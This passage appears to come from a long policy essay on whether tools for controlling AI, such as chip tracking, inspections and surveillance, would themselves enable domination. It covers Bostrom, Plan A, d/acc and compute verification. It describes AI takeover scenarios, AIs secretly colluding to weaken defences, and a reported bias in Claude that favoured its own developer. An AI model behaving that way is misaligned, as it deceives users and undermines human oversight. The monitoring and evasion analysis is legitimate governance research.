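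Drug law is also an awkward precedent. Alexander grants that the ban on cocaine brought intrusive policing, but he expects the chip rules to work like the rules for Xanax factories. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration enforces both. It can regulate factories with paperwork because they are few, large and easy to find, whereas police have to search for cocaine dealers, who are numerous and hidden.

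AI developers are currently much more like the factories. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing required for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three a year. If that continues, the same model would take about 0.06–0.12% of those devices four years later (3⁴ = 81). That is still millions of devices, which would be very hard to link up in secret, but the number would keep falling.

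If consumer hardware production approached twice its present level, Plan A would have governments limit it through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander thinks that a redesign is more likely and that nobody would need a licence to own a laptop in either case. But a redesign would not change the billions of devices people already had. Until those wore out, a government worried about them would have to leave them alone or search homes.

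## The view that going without the tools is more dangerous

Some people accept that tools for stopping AI projects could become tools of domination and want them anyway, because they expect something worse without them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known argument of this kind, suggests that some future invention may destroy civilisation unless governments can watch and restrain people far more closely than they do now. More recently, the AI Futures Project has argued that an AI race would itself leave one company or government in command, so supervising AI could make domination less likely.

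### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

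Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in 1933 and persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics, but dismissed students guess the reason and scientists abroad find the same method. In the optimistic version, after people have destroyed several cities, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse entirely.

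The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

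1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

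- **Type 1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is almost certain to cause devastation.
- **Type 2a ("safe first strike"):** a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong reasons to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if whichever side attacked first could have escaped retaliation.
- **Type 2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many people each gain a little by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
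- **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden danger, so even people who cooperate well go ahead with it and destroy civilisation by accident.

Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a type 2a case, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to a more reckless rival. AI could also become a type 1 problem later if the computing power needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling.

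### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks ending all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing particularly dangerous research could buy time. He also thinks changing people's motives would do surprisingly little about type 1 dangers. If the number of destructive people needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, each equally likely, then halving the number of such people would lower the chance of devastation by only about 7.5 percentage points (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3, and 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075). Bostrom's own rough figure is a reduction of 5% or 10%.

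That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they badly want to refuse. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, even one country that didn't monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else.

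Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Such power is very close to domination. His argument gives people a reason to want somebody to have it, but doesn't show that the right party is likely to get it.

It also supports less surveillance of AI than readers might expect. He doubts that watching citizens would help much with type 2a dangers, and thinks it could make them worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively. His reasoning supports checks on a few companies and governments as long as dangerous AI needs enormous data centres, and would support watching everybody only if ordinary computers became sufficient.

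### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what extreme policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to AI systems. When the AI detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews it and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors monitor them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways a government could use the system. In a milder version, only people on a list of "heightened concern" would wear tags.

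He calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate based on the cost of cameras, data storage and officers. All the equipment is getting cheaper, and he thinks savings on crime might more than cover the bill, so the expense is unlikely to prevent such a system for long.

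The safeguards he describes are meant to stop rogue officers, but they would do little to stop a government that told the AI to treat a union meeting as suspicious.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom argues against waiting for a black ball before building such a system, because building it would take many years and there might be only hours or days of warning. A laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to use the result for mass murder. Governments might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

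He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a would-be despot would find the system ready for use. He writes that building it is risky "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned." He quotes a warning that for many years the police might activate compulsory cameras in homes only with a warrant, until somebody malicious or panicking took charge.

He thinks structured transparency could reduce the risk. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a crisis, and that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. In a note, he concedes that a system with good protections could inspire others to build systems without them.

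The argument about crises is a good one, since a government that had just lost a city would probably not spend two years designing safeguards. But the same frightened government could remove the safeguards from a system it already had, which would take much less time than building a new system.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom advocates mass surveillance or only examines it. Critics cite the summary at the start of his paper, where he writes that a general ability to cope with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". His defenders point out that he offers this as one consideration among several and gives no overall verdict. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but warns that despots could suppress rebellions more easily.

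The defenders are right that he does not recommend building the panopticon, but he does more than describe a possibility. If he is right that nothing weaker offers general protection, anyone who thinks the hypothesis is probably true needs a strong reason not to build it.

### Antidotes and liberal institutions

One critic argues that surveillance on this scale would be a bad idea even if black balls exist and survival is all that matters. The critic says dangerous inventions usually have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines and masks against engineered viruses, and faster progress would bring them sooner. A global surveillance state would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and it would hold back inventions that might strengthen its subjects while developing nuclear weapons and AI for itself. It also might not use its power to prevent disasters, just as almost every country could end wasteful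 farm subsidies but almost none does.

Another reader objected that inventing an antidote is different from distributing it, since an attacker has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. This seriously weakens the idea that faster progress is safer. The same reader suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only for a limited period of unusual danger. The critic answered that this would require a reliable way to take the powers back, which Bostrom does not provide. The critic's argument is stronger, because Bostrom explains why a government would need great power to prevent devastation but not how anyone could make sure it used the power for that.

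Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but wants to keep liberal institutions. He contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments remain as weak as they are now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but has begun to doubt it.

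To show how a vulnerable world could look safe, he describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Ordinary fires do not burn there, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, somebody could ignite the sand and burn everything in the fire's path. The thousands of years without a fire would not have been evidence that the planet was safe.

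Nielsen wants to make markets and other liberal institutions reward protective technology, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harm they do. A tax could change the behaviour of a company that wants profits, but it would not deter someone who wanted to destroy civilisation. Nielsen also proposes "provably beneficial surveillance".

Bostrom himself suggests starting with more modest measures: background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of important equipment, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that not everyone needs a DNA synthesis machine. These resemble the rules for drug factories to which Scott Alexander compares chip regulation. Bostrom warns that such measures would work against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

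### A race that ends with one winner

Kokotajlo argues that refusing to supervise AI would not keep power dispersed. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he describes how a race could put a few people in command even if their AI obeyed them.

Companies would first automate their own research, mostly in secret. AI would then improve so quickly that a few months' lead would become an enormous difference in ability. One to three companies would have far better AI than anyone else and would start taking over most of the world's jobs. They might be able to destroy their competitors, and would have a pressing reason to do so before the competitors caught up. If their AI also designed weapons and commanded robot armies, whoever controlled it could win a civil war or carry out a coup.

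Some of this power could arrive much earlier. Kokotajlo cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude advised people choosing between two jobs. Claude was more likely to favour the better-paid job if the employer was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. The difference was not huge, but he worries that a company could use an equally subtle bias across millions of conversations to influence an election, and that nobody could prove the bias was deliberate.

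He thinks an American president could not easily become a dictator by threatening American cities with nuclear weapons, but that superintelligence would be as useful against domestic opponents as against foreign enemies. Citizens of the country that won the race would therefore have reason to fear the result too.

### Plan A and its alternatives

The AI Futures Project compares five courses that an American president might take around 2029:

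| Plan | What happens | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| D ("do nothing") | American companies automate AI research as fast as they can | None |
| C ("burn the lead") | The race continues, but the US uses its lead over China to add safety rules | A few months |
| B | The US follows Plan C and also tries to sabotage Chinese AI | A few months, plus any delay that sabotage causes in China |
| A | The US and China agree to slower, more open development that each can verify | About a decade, or longer if necessary |
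| S ("shut it all down") | An international deal stops new AI systems, while existing ones keep running | As long as the deal lasts |

In the project's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States will not let China verify US compliance. The United States then has to keep its safety rules weak enough that China does not overtake it. Sabotage might allow stricter rules, but it also brings conflict between nuclear powers and still aims to leave one country ahead.

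Under Plan A, developers would publish how they train their most powerful systems, so other companies and countries could catch up and outsiders could look for hidden loyalties in the systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would work somewhat like ingredient labels on food. If only a government auditor saw the information, the auditor could restrain a company, but nobody could tell whether the president had secretly ordered the AI to be loyal to him. The plan would also limit the growth of computing and robots, and it would pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds so that they kept some economic power after losing their jobs.

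The project's members concede several points. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of them objected to the stereotype that AI safety researchers want to concentrate power for the greater good, but admitted that it "has some basis in reality". The member said that various earlier safety proposals basically fit the stereotype, and considered the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI as bad or worse. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a defender of the plan also granted that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, a real disadvantage if they are likely to abuse that role.

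Kokotajlo claims only that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the other four plans would, not less concentrated than it is today. When his interviewer asked whether public scrutiny would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, he said it would not be enough.

### Would supervision concentrate less power?

Even if a race would concentrate power, Plan A might not concentrate it less. The comparison depends first on how quickly AI improves once it does most AI research. If progress speeds up only gradually, rivals can keep copying each other and nobody gains a lasting lead. Competition would then spread power without a treaty, and supervision would mainly make governments stronger. Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger if a short lead can grow into an overwhelming one.

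Plan A would also do more to spread power between countries than within them. If China's AI is as good as America's, the United States cannot easily dominate China, but a Chinese dissident is no safer from the Chinese government. One critic fears that the deal could help an autocracy stay in power forever. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender asked whether critics had their own proposal for preventing authoritarian government, and said that Plan A at least gives the public more information and gives more companies access to advanced AI. That is a reasonable reply to people who prefer a race, because a race would not help the dissident either. But Plan A would still protect people much less from domination by their own government than from conquest by another.

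Some of the technology the plan relies on could also help either rulers or the people trying to hold them to account. In the *AI 2040* scenario, companies invent reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take tests. Kokotajlo acknowledges that rulers could instead use them to find and remove potential whistleblowers. He opposes a ban because a government might build lie detectors in secret and be the only one to have them. He would rather have many independent companies make them, so that voters could choose testers they trusted. This might work where voters can remove a politician who refuses the test, but a dictator could decline to take it.

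The deal might also collapse. Kokotajlo estimates that countries could then resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, which is why Plan A calls for them to destroy the newer data centres if the deal fails. But governments would still have the legal powers and trained inspectors they had acquired in the meantime.

Plan S is the strongest alternative to Plan A. An author of the scenario wrote in the AI Futures Project's online discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". It would avoid much of the social upheaval, including the lie detectors. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a new president might abandon a halt before anyone had solved the underlying problems, whereas under Plan A work continues towards a point where the restrictions can end.

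Running a secret laboratory would also be more tempting if countries had dismantled the chip industry. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would lag behind the public ones, but after such a halt the same project might have a large advantage. Governments enforcing the halt would have to search harder for hidden chips, which would give them more power over everybody else.

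## The view that the tools should not be built and defences should be spread instead

Some critics of Plan A oppose building worldwide controls on AI, because a government cannot misuse a power it never acquires. They would rather deal with problems as they appear. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants to spread technology that makes people harder to attack, so that they depend less on a powerful protector.

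### Critics of Plan A

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, writes in comments that Zvi quotes that Plan A has "anti-authoritarian intent" but that its "actual proposals are profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' speech and restrict searches.

Naam supports some regulation, including outside audits of AI companies. He says he would change his mind about Plan A if he saw evidence that AI could improve extremely fast, escape human control and plausibly want to do harm. He doubts that AI could improve that fast because he thinks each improvement takes much more effort than the last.

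Zvi replies that Naam describes a decentralised, private and free society without explaining how it would survive superintelligence. This is a fair complaint, but a plan can be dangerous even if its critics have nothing better. Zvi also argues that existing laws violate the spirit of those amendments more badly, which is a poor reason to add more violations.

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok objects to giving up property rights and handing "lots of power to new institutions" without an extremely clear account of the risks and solutions. He asks what researchers could have learned during an AI pause in 2023 that would have helped with the safety of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from 2026. Developers have made AI safer while making it more capable, and he expects this to continue because customers want AI they can control.

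Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that Plan A would pause only after developers had built AI as capable as the best human experts. His reply deals with Tabarrok's example but not with his main objection, since governments would still set up the new institutions years before anyone knew the solutions.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces nine objections from Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind. He argues that states have enabled more of history's horrors than companies have, so moving power from AI companies to governments does not solve the problem. He also points out that Plan A's inspections are designed to catch a country breaking the deal, not a government abusing its own equipment. That equipment would include network taps, which copy the data passing through a data centre.

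Krier prefers "muddling through", the trial and error by which societies usually handle new technology. He makes an exception for a few dangers, such as engineered diseases, that call for precautions. He wants many competing institutions instead of one global regime. He also thinks people learn to make AI safe largely by building it. If developers had stopped at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they would understand much less than they do now.

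The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A would allow ten years of muddling through, while a race would allow a few months. It also argued that the American government can already see into data centres and commandeer companies, so the taps would mainly let the public and other countries see what only the government can see now. One reader objected that a government that uses its existing powers uses up a lot of political capital and may lose in court. This matters because a president who has to fight a company for access is more constrained than one whose inspectors already have equipment in the building.

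In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AGI could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state with far greater powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with AGI. Refusing to give governments new powers helps with the first danger but may make the second worse.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, opposed global control of AI well before Plan A. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, because many countries would never give up technology that their adversaries were developing. He preferred informal standards and constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies.

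### Buterin's d/acc

Muddling through would be safer if people were harder to hurt. Buterin's programme is called d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means that people should speed up protective technologies more than dangerous ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that the protection should not depend on giving more power to central authorities.

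| Field | Technologies that Buterin favours |
|---|---|
| Disease | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, virus detectors, vaccines with open designs |
| Computer security | Cryptography, secure and open hardware, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires) |
| Information | Prediction markets, corrections that users add to social media posts, AI assistants that run on their owner's device |
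| Physical security | Solar panels and batteries, secure food supplies, local defences against drones |

Buterin thinks rulers would find these tools hard to repurpose, partly because most of them are more useful for protecting people than for attacking them. An air filter, for example, cleans the air for everyone in the room and cannot be used to make arrests. The tools would also belong to many small owners, so a faction that took over the capital could not control them all from there.

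He also thinks easy defence removes one of the main excuses for domination. When attacking is easy, people live in constant danger, and someone can offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he contrasts technologies that "armor the sheep" with those that "hunt down all the wolves". Bostrom's panopticon is the second kind, and whoever ran it could decide who counted as a threat.

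Central authorities can cause disasters too, and Buterin gives Covid as an example. Governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a lasting political backlash.

But Buterin supports slowing the development of superintelligence as well as spreading defences, and if the danger became urgent, he would accept a way to pause most of the world's industrial AI chips at once. He agrees with Naam and Krier that central power is dangerous, but he does not rule out every tool they oppose.

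Since 2025 the programme has produced some results. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) describes a vaccine that was designed with AI, paid for by Buterin's fund Balvi, and heading for clinical trials in Australia. TodayOnChain reported that Buterin had committed about $45 million of his own cryptocurrency to open and secure hardware, software and biotechnology. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports his argument that AI would make formal verification one of the most important tools in computer security.

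Paying for these defences remains a problem. Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, wants more funding and better vetting of which projects actually reduce harm. Buterin admits that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary ways of making a profit, and that companies keep the leading work in most of these fields proprietary. He suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment legally liable if an AI hacks that equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give businesses a reason to pay for better security without regulators having to inspect them.

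### Critch's pivotal process

Andrew Critch's alternative to a pivotal act, which he calls a pivotal process, also relies on many separate institutions. Several states and companies would each bring about part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". People would make the internet much more secure and build a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to physically disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices while various governments installed them in their own territory. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that this would be safer partly because the world would change gradually.

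Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. Another reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia. Firing across the border could start a war, and a false alarm would destroy innocent people's equipment.

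Critch's process spreads the work of building the system, which reduces the danger from any one builder. But somebody still has to decide when to activate the devices. If each country controls only the devices on its own soil, no country gains power over the others, but one that wants to keep its rogue AI can leave its devices off. A global command could overrule that country, but it could also disable the computers of a government it disliked. The immune system is therefore much closer to the tools that Naam and Krier fear than to an air filter.

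### Whether defences would stop a superintelligence

The main objection to relying on dispersed defences is that a superintelligence would get past them. Buterin addressed this in his response to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. In one of its endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He criticised the scenario for giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences much as they are. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors.

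Buterin argues that the defences would not have to win outright, because a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He sets three conditions: the AI must not control all local security forces, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks formal verification could meet the second condition, because developers with good bug-finding AI could fix their software before releasing it. Personal AI assistants that warn their owners about manipulation could help with the third.

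Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that spreading defences is better where possible, but that often it isn't possible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody has learned how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal assistants that Buterin wants could not exist. He also expected a six-month lead to be decisive, and thought a company would probably fall more than three months behind if it took the time to make its AI trustworthy.

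The AI researcher Abram Demski added that AI would be designing the defences by then. If the best systems were secretly working together, they could delay or weaken any defence capable of stopping them.

Tom Davidson, who researches the speed of AI progress, was more hopeful. He thought an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders six months behind could still catch up. He also proposed a check for sabotage, in which a company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some reason to suspect the AI.

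Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what such an omission meant. He compared them to the public today, which cannot easily tell whether OpenAI is behaving reasonably or gathering power. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, imagined a whole company that backed the search for defences. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different if the company also distrusted its AI.

Yudkowsky objected on more practical grounds, asking why, if defences naturally keep up with dangers, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Even Covid did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. This is a serious problem for d/acc, because defences such as filters only protect people if someone buys them.

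Most of these objections concern an AI that nobody controls. If a president or a company uses an obedient AI to dominate people, somebody has already learned how to make AI loyal. Others might learn it too, and citizens could then have loyal assistants of their own. They would still be in trouble if the ruler's AI were far better than theirs. Buterin raises this worst case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, in which whoever finds a sudden breakthrough uses it to find all the other breakthroughs and then takes over everything.

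Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, which is why he wants advanced AI to spread widely. Zvi considers d/acc worthwhile but not enough against superintelligence. Nobody in the exchange gave a good reason to oppose spreading defences. The case for spreading them *instead of* building controls is much weaker, because it depends on nobody gaining a large lead, and a large lead is what the controls are supposed to prevent.

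### Misusing a virus detector

Defensive technology might also have coercive uses. In a story that Buterin sets in 2042, people carry pocket devices that can detect a new virus from a single breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and a pandemic dies out within two months. The devices share their data using cryptography that makes it hard to identify individuals or use the data for anything else.

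A government could use much the same device to control people. It could require a negative result from everyone entering a railway station, record who took each test, and keep a union organiser at home by declaring her infected. More capable detectors would increase the danger. Buterin wants sensors that can recognise viruses nobody has seen before, and these would have to read unfamiliar genetic sequences. A machine that can read any sequence in the air might also be able to identify people from the DNA they shed.

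Buterin's own rough figures show why a government might be tempted to force people to quarantine. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Where nobody is immune, someone with measles infects about 15 others. All three measures together would cut that to about 0.8, and the disease would die out. Without quarantine, it would fall only to 2.5 (15 ÷ 6), and the disease would keep spreading. If too few people stayed at home voluntarily, the government would have a strong reason to make them. It would not have this reason with a disease that spread from each person to three others, because cleaner air alone would cut that number to 0.75.

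Wide ownership of detectors would still make some abuses harder. If thousands of people had their own, a government could not easily invent an outbreak to ban a demonstration, or deny a real one. The organiser could test herself again and publish the result. This protection depends on people being able to buy detectors that the government doesn't control.

Other defences can help rulers without any modification. Formally verified software would keep hackers out of the secret police's files as well as out of hospitals. Secure hardware is even closer to the tools that Buterin's programme is meant to make unnecessary. Buterin notes that many of the technologies needed to protect hardware from attack would also help countries verify a treaty on AI chips. If a chip lets its owner check that nobody has tampered with it, it could also let a government inspector check what the owner has been running.

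## Whether monitoring of AI chips can be kept to its purpose

Compute monitoring can involve counting AI chips, which reveals where companies keep their computers, or reading what people ask an AI, which reveals their illnesses, their business plans and the candidates they support. The risk of abuse therefore depends mostly on whether governments can limit monitoring to counting chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

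New chips are easy to trace because few companies make them. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that the factories need. Under the agreement they drafted at MIRI in November 2025, inspectors would follow each new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a registered data centre.

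Existing chips would take more work. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

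The limit of 16 fits the agreement's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations, and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

Plan A works in much the same way. The US and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace old ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country could audit the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips.

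Tracing chips reveals little about anyone's private life. An H100 costs about $40,000, so almost all registered owners would be companies, universities and government agencies. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors can verify now or will soon be able to.

Finding the last few chips would require the most intrusive searches. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty with those below 100. To find the small ones, police might have to go through financial records, interview technicians and investigate suspected smugglers. Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to become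 dangerous. MIRI's limit is stricter, which gives police more reason to keep looking.

### Telling training from use

Once the chips are in registered buildings, inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for. Mainly, they have to distinguish training a new AI from inference, which means running an existing AI to answer questions or do work.

Inspectors can look for signs of training without reading the data that chips process. MIRI's agreement would let them install cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and slow down the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would take more than a day (10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 28 hours). But the same connection could still carry over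 a million words of conversation every second. Developers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller updates, so slow connections may not be enough to prevent training on their own.

Companies training medium-sized models would have to reveal much more. They would submit all their code and give inspectors supervised access to all their training data, which might include medical or banking records. The facility would log what the inspectors looked at, and the inspectors could not take any storage devices away.

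AI researchers would lose the most privacy. The US and China could interview them, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that seemed especially risky.

Ordinary users would lose very little privacy, at least at first. Scher and colleagues judged that the AIs of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for anyone to make substantial progress towards superintelligence just by running them, so inspectors would have little need to know what people were asking. They warn that monitoring inference will become harder as AI improves, and that an AI able to automate AI research would require more invasive controls. Models are already much more capable than they were in August 2025, and the longer governments wait to sign such an agreement, the more of people's conversations it may have to cover.

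### Research centres and inference centres

Plan A lets AI keep improving, so its inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how companies train it. The plan separates research data centres, where companies can train new models, from inference data centres, which can run only approved ones.

Almost everything in the research centres would be public. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on half-trained models, and a public database would record all data going in or out. Model weights and some training data would stay in a separate database that nobody could read directly. To make the weights harder to steal, the centres would limit outgoing data to about a megabyte a second.

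The AI Futures Project also considered showing the research only to auditors, or sealing the researchers inside the building. It very roughly estimates that 67% of new algorithms would leak if the research were open, 47% if only auditors saw it, and 14% if the researchers were sealed in. It still prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Openness would also help outsiders find hidden loyalties, unless the US and China had agreed to conceal them.

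But publishing research does not protect users' privacy. Plan A would treat them differently depending on what they used AI for:

- **AI research** would take place inside the research centres, under the closest supervision.
- **Other dangerous work**, such as building chip-making equipment or studying engineered pandemics, could take place in the inference centres, which would have to log it.
- **Everything else**, including casual conversation and most legal and medical work, could run under zero data retention, but only on AIs that were behind the frontier.

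Guards would carry all logs of dangerous work, and some logs of ordinary use, to the research centres for safety researchers to study. A lawyer who used the best available AI on a client's case would therefore have to accept that someone might keep a record of that work.

### Taps and caps

In July 2026 a critic who doubted that Plan A was really a deal described the limits it would place on private use. The critic gave three worldwide caps, which add up to about 100.1 billion H100-equivalents:

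| Rule on records | Cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Full zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that operators would keep a random sample of conversations.

These shares would apply only if the world filled all three caps, and 100 billion H100-equivalents is about twelve per person. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, the caps alone would let nearly everyone have at least probabilistic protection, but full protection would still cover only 0.2% of the computing power (100,000 ÷ 50 million). The AI Futures Project's account of the plan is consistent with this, since it reserves full zero data retention for weaker AIs. The member who replied to the critic also did not dispute the figures.

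The critic objected even more strongly to the equipment. Plan A would put optical taps on the data centres' cables, which the critic expected to give governments physical access to plaintext (readable text). Plan A includes elaborate measures to stop either country from leaving the deal, but the critic found no comparable measures to stop them from abandoning zero data retention.

The member replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S, the international halt, partly because fewer companies would have advanced AI. They added that Plan A would still work with much more zero data retention. If so, negotiators could raise the low caps and still stop dangerous AI. But somebody could use a private AI for banned research, and the better the AI, the more a government would worry about that.

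Another defender made the common argument that the American government can already see this data. A reader answered that the government can demand only the records a company has, and only with good reason to suspect wrongdoing. The difference matters because a company that deletes its users' messages has nothing to hand over, but a tap can copy the messages before the company deletes them.

### Checking without reading

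Engineers are trying to design taps that do not give inspectors readable text. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which inspectors receive only hashes, which are short codes calculated from pieces of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the data.

The company keeps the text itself. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the company has to put the matching records into a secure computer. The computer checks them and reports only what both sides have agreed to, such as whether the work was permitted.

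Random checks can catch cheating even if inspectors examine only a small fraction of jobs. If they check a fraction *p* of all jobs, a company that runs *k* forbidden jobs escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1%, the company has a 37% chance of escaping detection if it runs 1,000 forbidden jobs, but less than a 1% chance if it runs 5,000. If inspectors also limit the size of each job, training a large model would require far more than 5,000 jobs.

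Even so, an AI service with a billion conversations a day would send a million of them into the secure computer. Nobody would read them unless the computer leaked, but a leak too slow to be useful for stealing a model could still expose a lot of private text. At 1,000 bits a second, a thief would need about 250 years to steal a trillion-parameter model, but could take nearly two million words of conversation a day.

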